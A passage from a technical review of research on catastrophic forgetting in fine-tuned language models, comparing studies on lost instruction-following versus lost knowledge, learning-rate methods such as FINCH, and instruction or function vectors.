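Padmanabhan and colleagues describe the drop after training on KUP as roughly 8 to 15 points, though Llama lost 17. Training on BioASQ did much less harm. They suggest that BioASQ was less of a departure for the models, which could already answer at least two thirds of the questions about it. But they also chose the learning rate that best taught each model the new material in each collection, and for three of the four models the KUP rate was two to four times the BioASQ rate. Only Qwen2.5-3B trained at the same rate on both, and it lost 8.3 points after KUP and 1.8 after BioASQ, so the learning rate can't be the whole explanation.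 KUP also has about 50% more documents, which means more updates.

The learning rate still matters a great deal. In a second experiment, Padmanabhan and colleagues tried ten rates and kept the run that learned the most without losing more than about 5 points on IFEval, maths or coding. Llama's IFEval loss on KUP shrank from 17.1 points to 3.2, while its score on questions about the new facts fell from 35.1 to 33.9. Qwen2.5-7B's score on the new facts fell further, from 40.9 to 36.3, but its IFEval loss shrank from 14.9 points to 4.0. The losses are small partly because the researchers selected runs that met this limit, so the more useful finding is that the models kept between two thirds and nine tenths of the original gain in new knowledge.

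Their own method, DiSC, uses two copies of the chat model. One copy is frozen and is given the beginning of a document, from which it predicts the next sentence. The other copy isn't given the beginning and is trained to match the frozen copy's probabilities rather than the document's exact words. It can match them only by storing what the beginning said. Under the same selection rule, DiSC raised the new-fact scores of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama to 44.2 and 44.9, higher than ordinary fine-tuning at any reported learning rate. Their IFEval scores fell by 3.0 and 6.1 points.

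### Does fine-tuning undo post-training?

After KUP, the models lost most on IFEval, competition maths and coding. These are also the skills that had improved most in post-training, which covers everything developers do to a model after pre-training, including instruction tuning. Padmanabhan and colleagues measured the correlation, across seven tests, between the points that post-training had added and the points that fine-tuning then removed. It was 0.83 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.94 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.98 for Llama, but only 0.56 for Qwen3-8B.

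They infer that fine-tuning moves a model back towards its pre-trained behavior. This is plausible for this kind of data, because pre-training also consists of predicting the next token of raw documents. If they are right, fine-tuning should improve a model where post-training had made it worse, which we would not expect from a general decline. Qwen3-8B fits this prediction on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The pre-trained version scored 56.5, the chat model 47.4, and the chat model after KUP 53.9.

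Other scores fit poorly with the idea that the models were only returning to their state before post-training. Post-training had lowered Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, from about 47 to 34.7. A return would have raised the score, but KUP lowered it further, to 26.9. Qwen2.5-7B's maths score rose from 27.4 to 49.9 in post-training, then fell to 24.5 after KUP, below the 27.4 that a return alone would have produced.

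The high correlations are also weaker evidence than they seem that fine-tuning makes a model more like its pre-trained version. With Qwen2.5-7B, post-training had added 22 to 24 points on each of IFEval, maths and coding, and fine-tuning removed 15, 25 and 9 respectively. Among these three tests, the size of the gain didn't predict the size of the loss. The correlation comes mainly from the difference between these three and the other four tests, where post-training had added little and fine-tuning removed little. In those four, the model mostly chooses among given answers, whereas in IFEval, maths and coding it has to write a full response. Anything that disrupts how a model writes would therefore lower its scores on the same three tests, even without making it more like its pre-trained version.

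Benchmark scores can't show whether a fine-tuned model is reverting to its pre-trained behavior, because two models can fail the same prompt in different ways. A better test would compare their answers. A reverting model should start to continue prompts instead of answering them, as a pre-trained model does. On IFEval, the fine-tuned models' scores fell only part of the way back to the pre-trained level. Llama lost a quarter of what post-training had added, and Qwen2.5-7B, the worst case, lost 63%.

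### Fine-tuning on facts and instructions

The hypothesis of a return is also hard to reconcile with a second study, in which the training data looked much more like chat. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, trained two models in a single stage on each of three datasets: questions and answers about 200 invented authors, chemistry questions with worked solutions, and the Alpaca instructions translated into Galician, a language spoken in north-western Spain. One model was the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B. The paper calls the other just Llama-3-8B, but it was presumably the instruction-tuned version too, because its IFEval score fell by 50 points under one method, and a purely pre-trained model of this kind would start far too low to fall that much.

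The table gives the change in IFEval score, with the result on the new task in brackets. For facts and chemistry, the result is the percentage of correct answers. For Galician, it is how often a judge preferred the trained model's Galician to the original model's, counting a tie as half a win. FINCH is the method Prashant and colleagues propose.

| Data and model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Small learning rate | LoRA | FINCH |
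|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, Qwen3-4B | −9.4 (83.5) | +3.1 (65.8) | −9.1 (82.3) | +0.5 (83.3) |
| Facts, Llama-3-8B | −21.7 (83.3) | −6.2 (69.5) | −15.7 (82.0) | 0.0 (84.3) |
| Chemistry, Qwen3-4B | −17.6 (62.5) | +4.9 (56.7) | −2.1 (51.7) | −4.4 (65.0) |
| Chemistry, Llama-3-8B | −23.3 (55.8) | −5.2 (51.7) | −2.9 (53.3) | +1.6 (56.7) |
| Galician, Qwen3-4B | −25.1 (89.0) | −0.1 (77.5) | −45.6 (90.5) | 0.0 (90.0) |
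| Galician, Llama-3-8B | −16.7 (97.0) | −4.1 (94.0) | −16.7 (97.0) | 0.0 (98.5) |

Qwen3-4B's instruction-following declined most after training on the Galician data, which are varied instructions with suitable answers. This kind of training should be the most likely to push a model away from its pre-trained behavior. The decline may have occurred because the model began to answer English prompts in Galician, which would break any constraint requiring a particular English word, but the paper doesn't report the language of the answers.

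The last row deserves less weight than the others. All ten IFEval changes that the paper reports for Llama on Galician, including six for methods left out here, are multiples of about 4.2 points. A test with only 24 prompts would produce this pattern, so a loss of 16.7 points may mean only four more failures.

LoRA's results are mixed. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that it kept the drop in IFEval score on KUP below 5 points for every model, though the models usually learned somewhat less new knowledge. Here, its results ranged from almost no harm on chemistry to the worst in the table.

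### A learning rate that depends on the loss

FINCH starts from a bound on how much harm a single update can do. An update changes the probability of an old answer by an amount that depends on the learning rate and on the gradient, which is the direction and size of the change that the new examples call for. The gradient can't be larger than a constant times the square root of the loss on those examples. Together these give

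$$\text{forgetting in one step} \le C_1\,\eta\sqrt{\mathcal{L}} + C_2\,\eta^2\mathcal{L},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the current batch of examples, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. Forgetting here means a rise in the loss on old tasks.

With the usual schedule, the learning rate climbs to its maximum within the first 5% of training and then declines. The largest steps therefore come when the new data are still unfamiliar and the loss is high, which is when the bound allows the most damage. FINCH instead sets

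$$\eta = \frac{\eta_{\text{base}}}{\sqrt{\bar{\mathcal{L}}+\varepsilon}},$$

with $\bar{\mathcal{L}}$ for a running average of recent losses, $\varepsilon$ for a small number that prevents division by zero, and an upper limit of 0.00005. If the loss falls from 4 to 0.25 during training, the learning rate rises fourfold, unless it reaches the limit first.

Across the table's six rows, FINCH reduced the average IFEval loss from 19.0 points to 0.4, and the models learned the new tasks about as well as with ordinary fine-tuning or slightly better. Prashant and colleagues report a 93% reduction in forgetting, a figure that also covers MMLU and two common-sense tests.

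The mathematics only motivates the rule, because an upper bound doesn't predict how much forgetting will happen and the proof assumes plain gradient descent. The experiments used AdamW, which rescales each update. The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning also slightly favors FINCH. Prashant and colleagues chose the ordinary runs by their results on the new task, without considering forgetting. They chose the small learning rate to keep average forgetting below 2 points, but it greatly reduced learning, especially of facts. They don't report results for learning rates in between, which gave a good compromise in the KUP experiments. Testing a schedule that raises the learning rate more slowly, regardless of the loss, would show how much of the benefit comes from a gentle start.

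### How much of the drop is shorter answers?

After ordinary fine-tuning on the invented authors, Qwen3-4B's average answer to an IFEval prompt shrank from 1,721 characters to 572. Prashant and colleagues think this explains part of the lower score. Shortness alone should lower scores on constraints such as a minimum length and raise them on constraints such as a maximum length, but the paper doesn't report scores by type of constraint.

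*InstructReplay* reports many more runs, using three instruction-tuned models, each trained on 9,600 short question-and-answer pairs from two subject areas. Across 60 trained versions, those whose answers had shortened the most also tended to lose the most on IFEval, with a rank correlation of 0.77. For two reasoning tests that require written answers, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.84. Knowledge scores fell far less when the researchers measured knowledge by the probabilities the models gave to the answer options.

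A rank correlation of 0.77 means that answer length accounts for about 60% of the variation in the ranking of IFEval changes, but it doesn't show that shorter answers caused 60% of the damage. Heavier training shortens answers and can also weaken instruction-following in other ways, and both effects would contribute to the correlation. In the paper's example, the model ignored an instruction to write in lowercase and replied with one sentence instead of the letter the prompt had asked for. This suggests a second effect besides brevity, because one sentence is no harder to write in lowercase than a whole letter. The model seems to have copied the general style of its training answers, including their brevity.

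IFEval scores also fell by 8 to 23 points after training on data that didn't teach brevity, namely KUP's news-style passages and chemistry questions with worked solutions. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports two other drops that are hard to attribute to length alone. Qwen3-8B acknowledged 99.6% of queries that weren't about food before fine-tuning on nutrition, and 10.7% afterwards. On MathIF, which requires a model to solve a maths problem while obeying a constraint such as writing in lowercase, fine-tuning lowered a strict measure of instruction-following from 50.1% to 21.3%.

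Shorter answers therefore probably explain a good part of the loss after training on brief facts, and less of the loss after other training. Researchers could measure how much they explain by scoring only constraints that length barely affects, such as writing in lowercase, or by asking the trained model for longer answers and testing it again.

### When scores barely move

Zhao, Land and colleagues (2026), in *Shorthand for Thought*, report almost no change. They wanted to make reasoning models cheaper to run by turning common phrases, such as "Let's check", into single tokens. They added 250 of these to each model's vocabulary and then fine-tuned it, in one stage, on about 114,000 examples of step-by-step reasoning. The table shows the percentage of IFEval prompts on which the models met every constraint, and the percentage of individual constraints they met:

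| Model | Prompts, before | Prompts, after | Constraints, before | Constraints, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 81.3 | 79.8 | 87.8 | 88.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 87.2 | 86.5 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 80.0 | 80.2 | 86.3 | 85.9 |

(For the DeepSeek model, the paper prints the two kinds of score the other way round. The percentage for prompts is almost always the lower one, so the columns were probably swapped.)

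No score moved by more than 1.5 points. The models are much larger than those in the other studies, but size is only one of several differences. Zhao and colleagues updated only the first three layers, the last layer, and the entries for the new tokens, so most of each network stayed the same. The training data also resembled what these models already write. All three were reasoning models, and a control run on the same data without the new tokens left the length of their reasoning almost unchanged.

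A high learning rate didn't prevent this result. Zhao and colleagues report a rate of 0.0002, ten times the highest that Padmanabhan and colleagues tried, although an appendix lists 0.00002 for a run described as otherwise identical. A rate that would damage a model when all its weights can change may do little harm when only a few can.

Size alone looks like a weak explanation. Among the models trained on KUP, Qwen2.5-7B lost nearly twice as many points as Qwen2.5-3B at the same learning rate. Nobody seems to have repeated the KUP experiment on a 70-billion-parameter model, or trained a small model on reasoning traces the way Zhao and colleagues did, so the effects of size and training can't yet be separated.

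The results fit better with the idea that unfamiliar data do more harm, as the bound behind FINCH suggests. KUP was less familiar to the models than BioASQ and did more damage. Reasoning traces were probably the most familiar data of all to the models that trained on them. However, one check by Padmanabhan and colleagues was inconclusive. They measured how far different training methods had shifted a model's predictions on the training documents. On KUP, larger shifts went with larger IFEval losses, but on BioASQ they went with smaller ones. Each correlation rests on only six runs.

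*Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) also reports stable scores. The model fully satisfied 82.5% of IFEval prompts before training and between 80.5% and 83.8% after training on each of three tasks. The training used a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs. The comparison doesn't include ordinary fine-tuning, so it can't show whether the method prevented a loss or whether ordinary fine-tuning on these tasks would also have been harmless. The scores also appear to come from a sample of 100 prompts, which is too few to reliably detect a loss of 2 or 3 points.

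### What instruction tuning costs in knowledge

Instruction tuning is itself further training, and it may also cause a model to forget things. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, from October 2025, compares released models with the versions they were made from, on 12 public multiple-choice benchmarks. According to the paper, averages hide forgetting, since remembering one American president doesn't make up for forgetting another. It therefore counts the questions that a model answered correctly before training and wrongly after, and separately counts those that went from wrong to right.

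Some of these changes are just luck. Suppose that a model guesses evenly among $k$ options whenever it doesn't know the answer. For every $k-1$ wrong guesses there will be one right guess, so if its accuracy is $a$, the share of questions it got right by luck is $(1-a)/(k-1)$. The researchers multiply this share, before training, by the error rate after training:

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}}).$$

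They subtract the result from the observed share of right-to-wrong changes. If accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70% and no wrong answers become right, 10% of the answers have turned wrong. The formula attributes 2 points to chance, leaving 8. (The paper's text gives about 6.)

This correction is too small if the questions a model can't answer are the same before and after training. For example, a model that scores 80% both times and has forgotten nothing knows 73.3% of the answers and guesses the rest. A quarter of the guesses are right the first time, and three quarters of those are wrong the second time, so 5% of all answers turn from right to wrong. The formula removes only 1.3 points of this. Models seem to repeat their guesses more often than this example assumes. INTELLECT-2, which apparently changed little in its further training, shows only 1.3% forgetting after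 the correction. The remaining error is probably a few points at most.

These are the corrected percentages for instruction tuning:

| Model | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.5 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.0 | 8.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.8 | 11.4 |

An average score would show a small improvement for every model and hide the losses. Gains and losses also varied by subject. In maths, the Qwen2.5 models gained 16 to 19 points and lost 4 to 8. In the culture category, they gained 3 to 8 and lost 12 to 17, but this category contains only two tests, one on sports and one on film recommendations. The knowledge category, which had some of the other large losses, includes an object-counting test. Larger models forgot slightly less. The paper's text says they also gained more, but its summary says they gained less.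 The Qwen2.5 figures mostly support the summary.

A model's answer can change without its knowledge changing. The pre-trained versions saw worked examples in the prompt, while the chat models saw only instructions, so a model may have known an answer both times but given it only once. The researchers think the gains come largely from instruction-tuned models being better at using what they already know.

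These figures measure what a model loses when it learns to follow instructions, whereas the IFEval studies test whether it later loses that ability. Some of the same paper's results bear on the later loss, because they come from instruction-tuned models that were then trained heavily on reasoning. Two models trained on reasoning about code changed 15% and 18% of answers from right to wrong. The instruction in the prompt was to end with the letter of the chosen option. The models sometimes gave the number instead when the options were numbers, or put the answer inside Python code. Such answers count as wrong even when the model chose the correct option, so part of what the paper records as forgotten knowledge is a failure to follow the instruction.

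## Experiments that separate lost knowledge from lost instruction-following

Researchers have tried to separate lost knowledge from lost instruction-following by asking the same question with and without an instruction, by grading an answer's content separately from its form, and by restoring a lost ability without retraining the model. Most conclude that models lose instruction-following rather than knowledge. Their experiments suggest that knowledge from pre-training is hard to erase, but knowledge gained during the task stream seems to last less well. Much of what they count as instruction-following is also a narrower skill, such as matching an answer to the right letter.

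### One question in two forms

*Refine Large Language Model Fine-tuning via Instruction Vector* tests the same piece of knowledge in two forms. In the plain form, the model is given the text $x$, "The capital city of Japan is", and should continue with $y$, "Tokyo". The paper calls $P(y \mid x)$ the knowledge probability. The instructed form adds an instruction $c$ to choose from four numbered cities. Tokyo is number 4, so the right output $y^c$ is "4", and $P(y^c \mid c, x)$ is the instruction probability. A model that gets the plain form right and the instructed form wrong presumably still knows the capital of Japan.

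The researchers trained LLaMA-2-7B-Chat with LoRA on six of the eight TRACE tasks, then tested it on four multiple-choice sets from outside the stream: CommonsenseQA, HellaSwag (choosing how a described scene continues), a set of school science questions, and the social science part of MMLU. By the end of the stream, average accuracy had fallen by 10.24 points in the instructed form and risen by 1.93 points in the plain form. This contrast is the basis for the paper's claim that models mainly forget how to follow instructions.

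The size of the drop is less certain than these figures suggest. For what seems to be the same training and four tests, the paper's main results table gives a 4.1-point fall, from 52.8 to 48.7, averaged over four runs. The plain score still didn't fall, so the contrast remains, but it may be less than half as large.

### What ranking by likelihood measures

For both forms, the researchers scored the most probable permitted answer instead of having the model write one. Suppose that after training on stance classification, the model gives "favor" a probability of 0.97, the correct answer "4" a probability of 0.01, and "1", "2" and "3" even less. If it wrote an answer, it would write "favor" and fail to follow the instruction. Ranking still counts the question as correct, because "4" is more probable than the other three numbers. Scored this way, the instruction probability misses the most obvious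 failure of instruction-following, in which a model answers everything with a class label.

The drop must have another cause. To do well in the instructed form, a model has to connect "Tokyo" with its number in the list, without favoring some numbers or letters for unrelated reasons. In this study, the prompts for stance and monetary policy asked for A, B or C. If a model learns from them that A is often right, or that A means support, it will pick the wrong letter more often on other tests. Such a model retains the knowledge and still replies with a letter, but it has lost a skill specific to multiple-choice questions. That loss is weak evidence of whether it can keep to a word limit or include a required keyword. Researchers could check for this bias by repeating each question with the options in a different order.

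The plain form isn't a pure test of knowledge either. For another task stream, the paper's plain prompt for news articles asks the model to classify the article with one of four labels, while its instructed prompt just lists four lettered topics after the article, so the prompt meant to test knowledge has the clearer instruction. In a word-list task, the plain prompt asks for the last word in the list and the instructed prompt asks for the same word in Spanish, so a model that had forgotten Spanish would appear to have lost instruction-following. These prompts didn't produce the 10.24 points, but they show how much the method depends on a good pair of prompts.

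The steady plain score is the better-supported part of the result. Six stages of narrow training apparently didn't erase the facts and common sense that these tests require, at least when the model only has to rank the right continuation of a text highest.

### Grading content apart from form

In *CoIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) asked the same question about multimodal models, which take images as well as text. They used LoRA to train three such models on eight tasks built from ten datasets. The tasks include answering science questions, naming the object in a photograph, reading text in images, and grounding (giving the coordinates of a box around a described object).

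Each answer received two scores. Truth Alignment measures agreement with the reference answer. For Reasoning Capability, the language model Qwen1.5-32B grades the answer's content from 0 to 10 and ignores its form. In one example, the model had to identify the colony shown on a map and answer with the letter of an option. After the last stage, the LLaVA model wrote "New Hampshire" instead of "B", which is wrong by Truth Alignment but gets full marks for Reasoning Capability.

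These are the averages over the eight tasks, calculated from the individual scores in the paper, with grades converted to a scale of 0 to 100:

| Model and score | Before the stream | After each task's own stage | End of stream | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, Truth Alignment | 7.1 | 61.4 | 28.7 | −32.6 |
| LLaVA, Reasoning Capability | 65.3 | 73.6 | 62.8 | −10.9 |
| Qwen-VL, Truth Alignment | 33.8 | 58.2 | 41.2 | −16.9 |
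| Qwen-VL, Reasoning Capability | 74.6 | 79.1 | 75.9 | −3.3 |
| MiniGPT-v2, Truth Alignment | 12.3 | 20.2 | 26.2 | +6.0 |
| MiniGPT-v2, Reasoning Capability | 66.8 | 66.8 | 66.8 | 0.0 |

LLaVA lost three times as many points on Truth Alignment as on Reasoning Capability, and Qwen-VL five times as many. *CoIN* therefore attributes forgetting mainly to a failure to align with instructions.

The first column of the table suggests instead that the models retained the content they learned from the stream no better than the form. LLaVA learned a great deal from the stream about the expected form of answers, which raised its Truth Alignment by 54 points, but its Reasoning Capability rose by only 8. It then lost 60% of its gain in Truth Alignment and all of its gain in Reasoning Capability, where it finished below its starting score. Qwen-VL lost 69% of its gain on one score and 72% on the other.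 Most of what the models retained was knowledge they already had before the stream began.

The average for Reasoning Capability also hides a large drop on one task, naming objects, where LLaVA's score fell from 97 to 55. The score fell from 96 to 65 when GPT-4 was the grader instead, and from 98 to 85 when AI researchers graded a random sample of the answers. Over all eight tasks, backward transfer was −11.5 with GPT-4's grades and −8.1 with the researchers' grades. The grades all show a moderate overall decline in content, but they differ a lot on how much LLaVA had forgotten about objects.

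Grounding is a bigger problem for the grader. The paper uses it as its leading example of retained knowledge, because LLaVA's Truth Alignment on this task fell from 31.27 to 0.83 (the text says 0.00) while its Reasoning Capability only fell from 58 to 52. But in a second run, with the tasks in alphabetical order, Truth Alignment on grounding fell from 37.7 to zero while Reasoning Capability rose from 75 to 94. MiniGPT-v2 never produced a correct box at any point, yet its Reasoning Capability score was above 90. A model with no correct boxes hasn't shown that it knows where anything is, so the grader is probably rewarding answers that merely look like coordinates.

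### Conventions that no instruction states

*CoIN* treats Truth Alignment as the sum of Reasoning Capability and instruction-following, so it attributes any shortfall that doesn't come from content to instruction-following. One of its examples doesn't fit this assumption. The trained LLaVA model was shown a photograph of a pickup truck and asked to name the object in a single word or phrase. It answered "Car", which the grader scored 8 out of 10 but Truth Alignment counted as wrong because the reference was "Pickup".

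"Car" is a single word for the object in the picture, so the model followed the instruction. It may also know what a pickup is. But it no longer uses the category names of ImageNet, the dataset behind this task, which the instruction never mentioned. Six of the eight tasks include the same request for a single word or phrase, so the model could learn only from the training data which kind of word is correct for each dataset.

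Capitalization can cause the same problem. *SAME* (2026) tracks a model's score on the science questions through the CoIN stream and attributes the first collapse largely to formatting. The next task, reading text in images, has mostly lowercase answers, and the model then answered the science questions in lowercase too. Exact-match scoring marks "b" wrong when the answer is "B", though a user would hardly consider that a failure to follow instructions. Training on ImageNet, whose labels are often capitalized, later restored part of the score without necessarily improving the model's grasp of science.

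Rewording the instruction helped little overall, as expected if the missing information is a convention. When CoIN picked each instruction at random from ten wordings, LLaVA's backward transfer improved only from −32.6 to −31.8. The science questions were an exception, with a final score of 54.8 instead of 21.3.

### How much forgetting does format explain?

To test whether format alone can cause forgetting, Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CRAM*, rewrote one set of questions about scientific figures in four answer formats, for example by turning multiple-choice questions into short-answer questions. They trained a model on one format and tested it on the other three. Its scores on those three fell sharply, and it often gave answers with the right content in the wrong form.

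All four versions required the same knowledge, so this is good evidence that a change of format is enough to produce what looks like severe forgetting. It doesn't show how much of the forgetting in an ordinary stream of tasks comes from format changes, because the training also kept refreshing the relevant knowledge, which later tasks in a stream normally don't do.

Chen, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *SEFE*, tried to measure the share. They distinguish superficial forgetting, where an answer has the wrong form, from essential forgetting, where the form is right and the content is wrong. To reduce the superficial kind, they converted 20% of each task's training examples into four other formats, so that every stage contained yes/no questions, multiple-choice questions, short answers, and brief and detailed explanations. They then added a penalty on changes to the weights that had mattered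 most for earlier tasks. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5 on the CoIN stream, with content again graded by a language model:

| Training | Final average, exact | Backward transfer, exact | Backward transfer, content |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 41.6 | −28.6 | −16.7 |
| With varied formats | 47.9 | −20.3 | −7.7 |
| With varied formats and the penalty | 58.6 | −10.5 | −4.7 |

Varying the formats removed 8.4 of the 28.6 points of forgetting, a little under a third, and the penalty on weight changes removed another 9.8. If format had caused most of the forgetting, varying the formats should have removed most of it, so this counts against the conclusion in *CoIN*. The results don't show exactly how much of the loss came from format errors and how much from lost knowledge, because varied formats may not have prevented every format error, and the penalty can preserve an answer format as well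 as a fact.

Object naming shows why lost knowledge is hard to separate from lost instruction-following. Its exact score at the end of the stream was 41.3 with LoRA alone, 39.3 with practice in five answer formats, and 83.1 once the penalty was added. The model needed to retain the particular category names, and whether those are knowledge or a convention is partly a matter of definition.

The content scores in the table also cast doubt on grading by a language model. A grader that ignored form should give similar results with and without varied formats, but the measured loss of content halved with them. *SEFE* explains that bad formatting can hide what a model knows. When a model answers a multiple-choice question with the coordinates of a box, no grader can tell whether it knew the answer. The grader also gave too much credit in some cases, often giving high marks to the answer "Yes" when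 it was unreliable or irrelevant to the question.

Some multimodal evidence favors the view that measured forgetting is largely reversible. *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025), which covers three model families and five new skills, finds that forgetting closely follows a shift in which outputs a model tends to produce, and that training on another task can undo it.

### Building an instruction vector

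Another way to test whether an ability has survived is to try to restore it without changing any weights. The instruction-vector study does this by adding a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal state.

A language model processes text in layers, each with several attention heads. A head gathers information from earlier positions in the text and adds its output, a vector, to the running representation at the current position. Earlier research found that when a prompt contains worked examples of a task, a few heads carry a compact description of the task. The study extracts that description in four steps.

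The researchers first give the model prompts with ten worked examples of a task, such as multiple-choice questions with their answers. They record the output of each attention head at the last position in the prompt and average it over many prompts that the model answered correctly. The average for head $k$ in layer $l$ is $\bar h_{lk}$. Averaging mostly cancels out the details of individual questions.

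They then look for the heads that matter. They shuffle the answers in the worked examples, so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task and the model usually fails. They replace the output of one head with its average from the intact prompts and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises:

$$\text{CE}_{lk} = P(y \mid \hat p, x;\ h_{lk}\to\bar h_{lk}) - P(y \mid \hat p, x),$$

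where $\hat p$ is the shuffled prompt. A large value means that this head alone brings back much of the information that the shuffling destroyed.

The instruction vector is the sum of the average outputs of the ten heads with the largest effects, $\theta = \sum_{(l,k)\in S}\bar h_{lk}$. Finally, the researchers give the model a question without worked examples and add the vector to its representation at one layer, $h_l \to h_l + \theta$.

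### What the vector restores

After training on the six TRACE tasks, the model's accuracy on CommonsenseQA was 3% without worked examples and 15% with ten of them. Adding the vector from the original model raised accuracy to 49%, and adding the vector from the trained model raised it to 47%.

CommonsenseQA questions have five options, so guessing would give 20%. A score of 3% suggests that most of the answers weren't valid options. (The 4.1-point and 10.24-point drops are in the average over four tests. At least the larger one was measured by ranking, which can't detect this kind of failure.) Part of the recovery may come from the model naming an option again, but that alone would only bring the score to about 20%. The vector is the same for every question, so it can't contain the answers, and the rest of the improvement must draw on knowledge still in the model.

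The model may still have lost some knowledge, since the vector also helps a model that hasn't forgotten anything. In the original model, it raised CommonsenseQA accuracy from 24% to 68%. If the later test used the same conditions, the fair comparison is between 68% before the stream and 47% to 49% after it, both with the vector, a loss of about 20 points.

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, extended the work to four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They extracted the vectors in the same way, now calling them function vectors, but scored the answers the models wrote instead of ranking permitted answers. They trained each model on streams of five tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions.

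Adding the original vector for HellaSwag raised scores on that test by 7.3 points on average. This somewhat overstates the gain, because the researchers tried five layers and reported the best. In another experiment, they subtracted the vector of the task the model had just learned, which raised a HellaSwag score from 39.5 to 49.1, or about 18 more correct answers out of 190.

Subtracting a vector gives better evidence than adding one that the model kept the ability. An added vector introduces a description of the task, so it may supply something the model had lost, whereas subtraction only weakens the influence of a different task and supplies nothing about HellaSwag. The missing control is to subtract the same vector from the original model. If that model's score also rose, the improvement would have little to do with forgetting.

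### Forgetting as a mistake about the task

Jiang and colleagues use a formula to describe what might go wrong. If $\theta$ stands for the task that the model takes itself to be doing, the probability of an answer is

$$P(y \mid x) = \int P(y \mid \theta, x)\,P(\theta \mid x)\,d\theta.$$

$P(\theta \mid x)$ is the probability that the model interprets input $x$ as task $\theta$, and $P(y \mid \theta, x)$ is the probability that it then answers $y$. Suppose a model gets 90% of science questions right when it treats them as science questions, and none when it treats them as stance questions. If training lowers the probability of the right interpretation from 0.95 to 0.3, accuracy drops from about 86% to 27%, even though the model knows as much science as before. Jiang and colleagues conclude that forgetting comes mainly from such changes in how the model interprets the task, and that new functions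 take precedence over old ones without overwriting them.

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) had already proposed this explanation in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*. They argue that fine-tuning biases a model towards the tasks in the fine-tuning data, so it misjudges which task a prompt calls for. They tested this by making prompts look less like the fine-tuning data while still requiring the same ability, for example by translating them into another language. This recovered some abilities that fine-tuning seemed to have removed.

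Changing the prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so an ability that reappears under a new prompt must still have been in the model. If the ability doesn't reappear, the result is inconclusive, because the model may have lost it or the new prompt may still have been too similar to the training data.

Results with worked examples in the prompt are a problem for the simplest version of this theory. Examples should make the task easier to identify, and they slightly helped the original LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. After training on the TRACE stream, however, adding examples lowered the model's accuracy by an average of 14.67 points. Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern. After training on five classification tasks, the model's HellaSwag score fell from 57.9 to 47.4 without examples, and from 59.0 to 24.2 with five examples.

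They explain this as a severe form of the same bias, in which the examples call up the wrong task even more strongly. The model may also have become worse at learning from examples. None of its training prompts contained any, so a prompt with five or ten had become unusual. In that case, it would have lost a general ability and not just misread a request.

Jiang and colleagues compared each test's function vector before and after training and found that scores were lower when the vector had changed more. This held for three of their four tests but not for counting objects, where the models often didn't forget anything. The correlation fits the idea that models misidentify the task, but general damage to the network could also change the vectors and lower the scores.

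### Training with the vectors

Both papers use the vectors to reduce forgetting. In the instruction-vector study, the researchers add the vector at full strength at the start of training and gradually fade it out, so the model learns the new task while the old description of it is active. An extra loss term keeps the model's predictions close to those it makes with the vector added. With LoRA on the TRACE tasks, this raised the final average on the four outside tests from 48.7 to 54.8, slightly above the original model's 52.8. With worked examples in the prompt, the average rose from 26.7 to 45.9, still well below the original model's 54.3. Scores on the training tasks hardly changed.

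Jiang and colleagues instead penalize changes in the outputs of the ten important heads and keep predictions close to those of the previous model with the vector added. For Llama-2-7B, this improved general scores across several existing methods by an average of 5.4 points without examples and 17.5 points with them. Results on the training tasks were mixed, ranging from a gain of 12.1 points to a loss of 8.8 on TRACE.

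The success of these methods only weakly supports the theory behind them, because anything that keeps a model close to its earlier state should reduce forgetting. Jiang and colleagues also tried averaging the weights of the original and the trained model, which doesn't involve function vectors. On three streams with LoRA, averaging improved performance on prompts with examples by about 60% as much as their own method did.

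### Does recovery show that the skill survived?

How much a successful recovery proves depends on what the researchers supplied to the model. A vector from the original model can show that the trained model still has the knowledge to answer individual questions, but not that it could still work out what to do. A vector from the trained model itself avoids this problem, although the researchers still have to choose worked examples for the right task and find prompts on which the model succeeds. Training on another task, even an unrelated one, changes the weights and could reteach the answer format.

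Nearly all the recovered abilities also date from before the task stream. Common sense and the ability to continue a story appear in many forms in pre-training data, so training on a few thousand examples of other tasks is unlikely to remove them. A skill learned from one dataset in one stage has much less data behind it. The instruction-vector study acknowledges that its training method mostly doesn't protect newly learned knowledge, and the scores in *CoIN* suggest that models lose most of what they learn during a stream. To test whether such knowledge is lost or only inaccessible, researchers need facts that a model can't have seen before, and the easiest way to get them is to invent them.

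## Experiments on invented facts and theories of forgetting

Researchers can invent people to get facts a model can't have seen before. If a birthday exists only in the researchers' data, they know when the model learned it, and a correct answer long afterwards means the fact stayed in the weights. In these experiments, models lose access to facts they still store, sometimes within a hundred steps of training, and can regain access without seeing the facts again. It is less clear how much this explains about instruction-following, because the models mostly answered the same few questions throughout.

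### A collapse within 150 steps

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, invented 200,000 people. Each has a random name and six attributes: birthday, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. Only the last follows from another attribute (the employer), so one person's biography gives away almost nothing about anyone else's. The researchers used part of this population to train a model from random weights in three stages:

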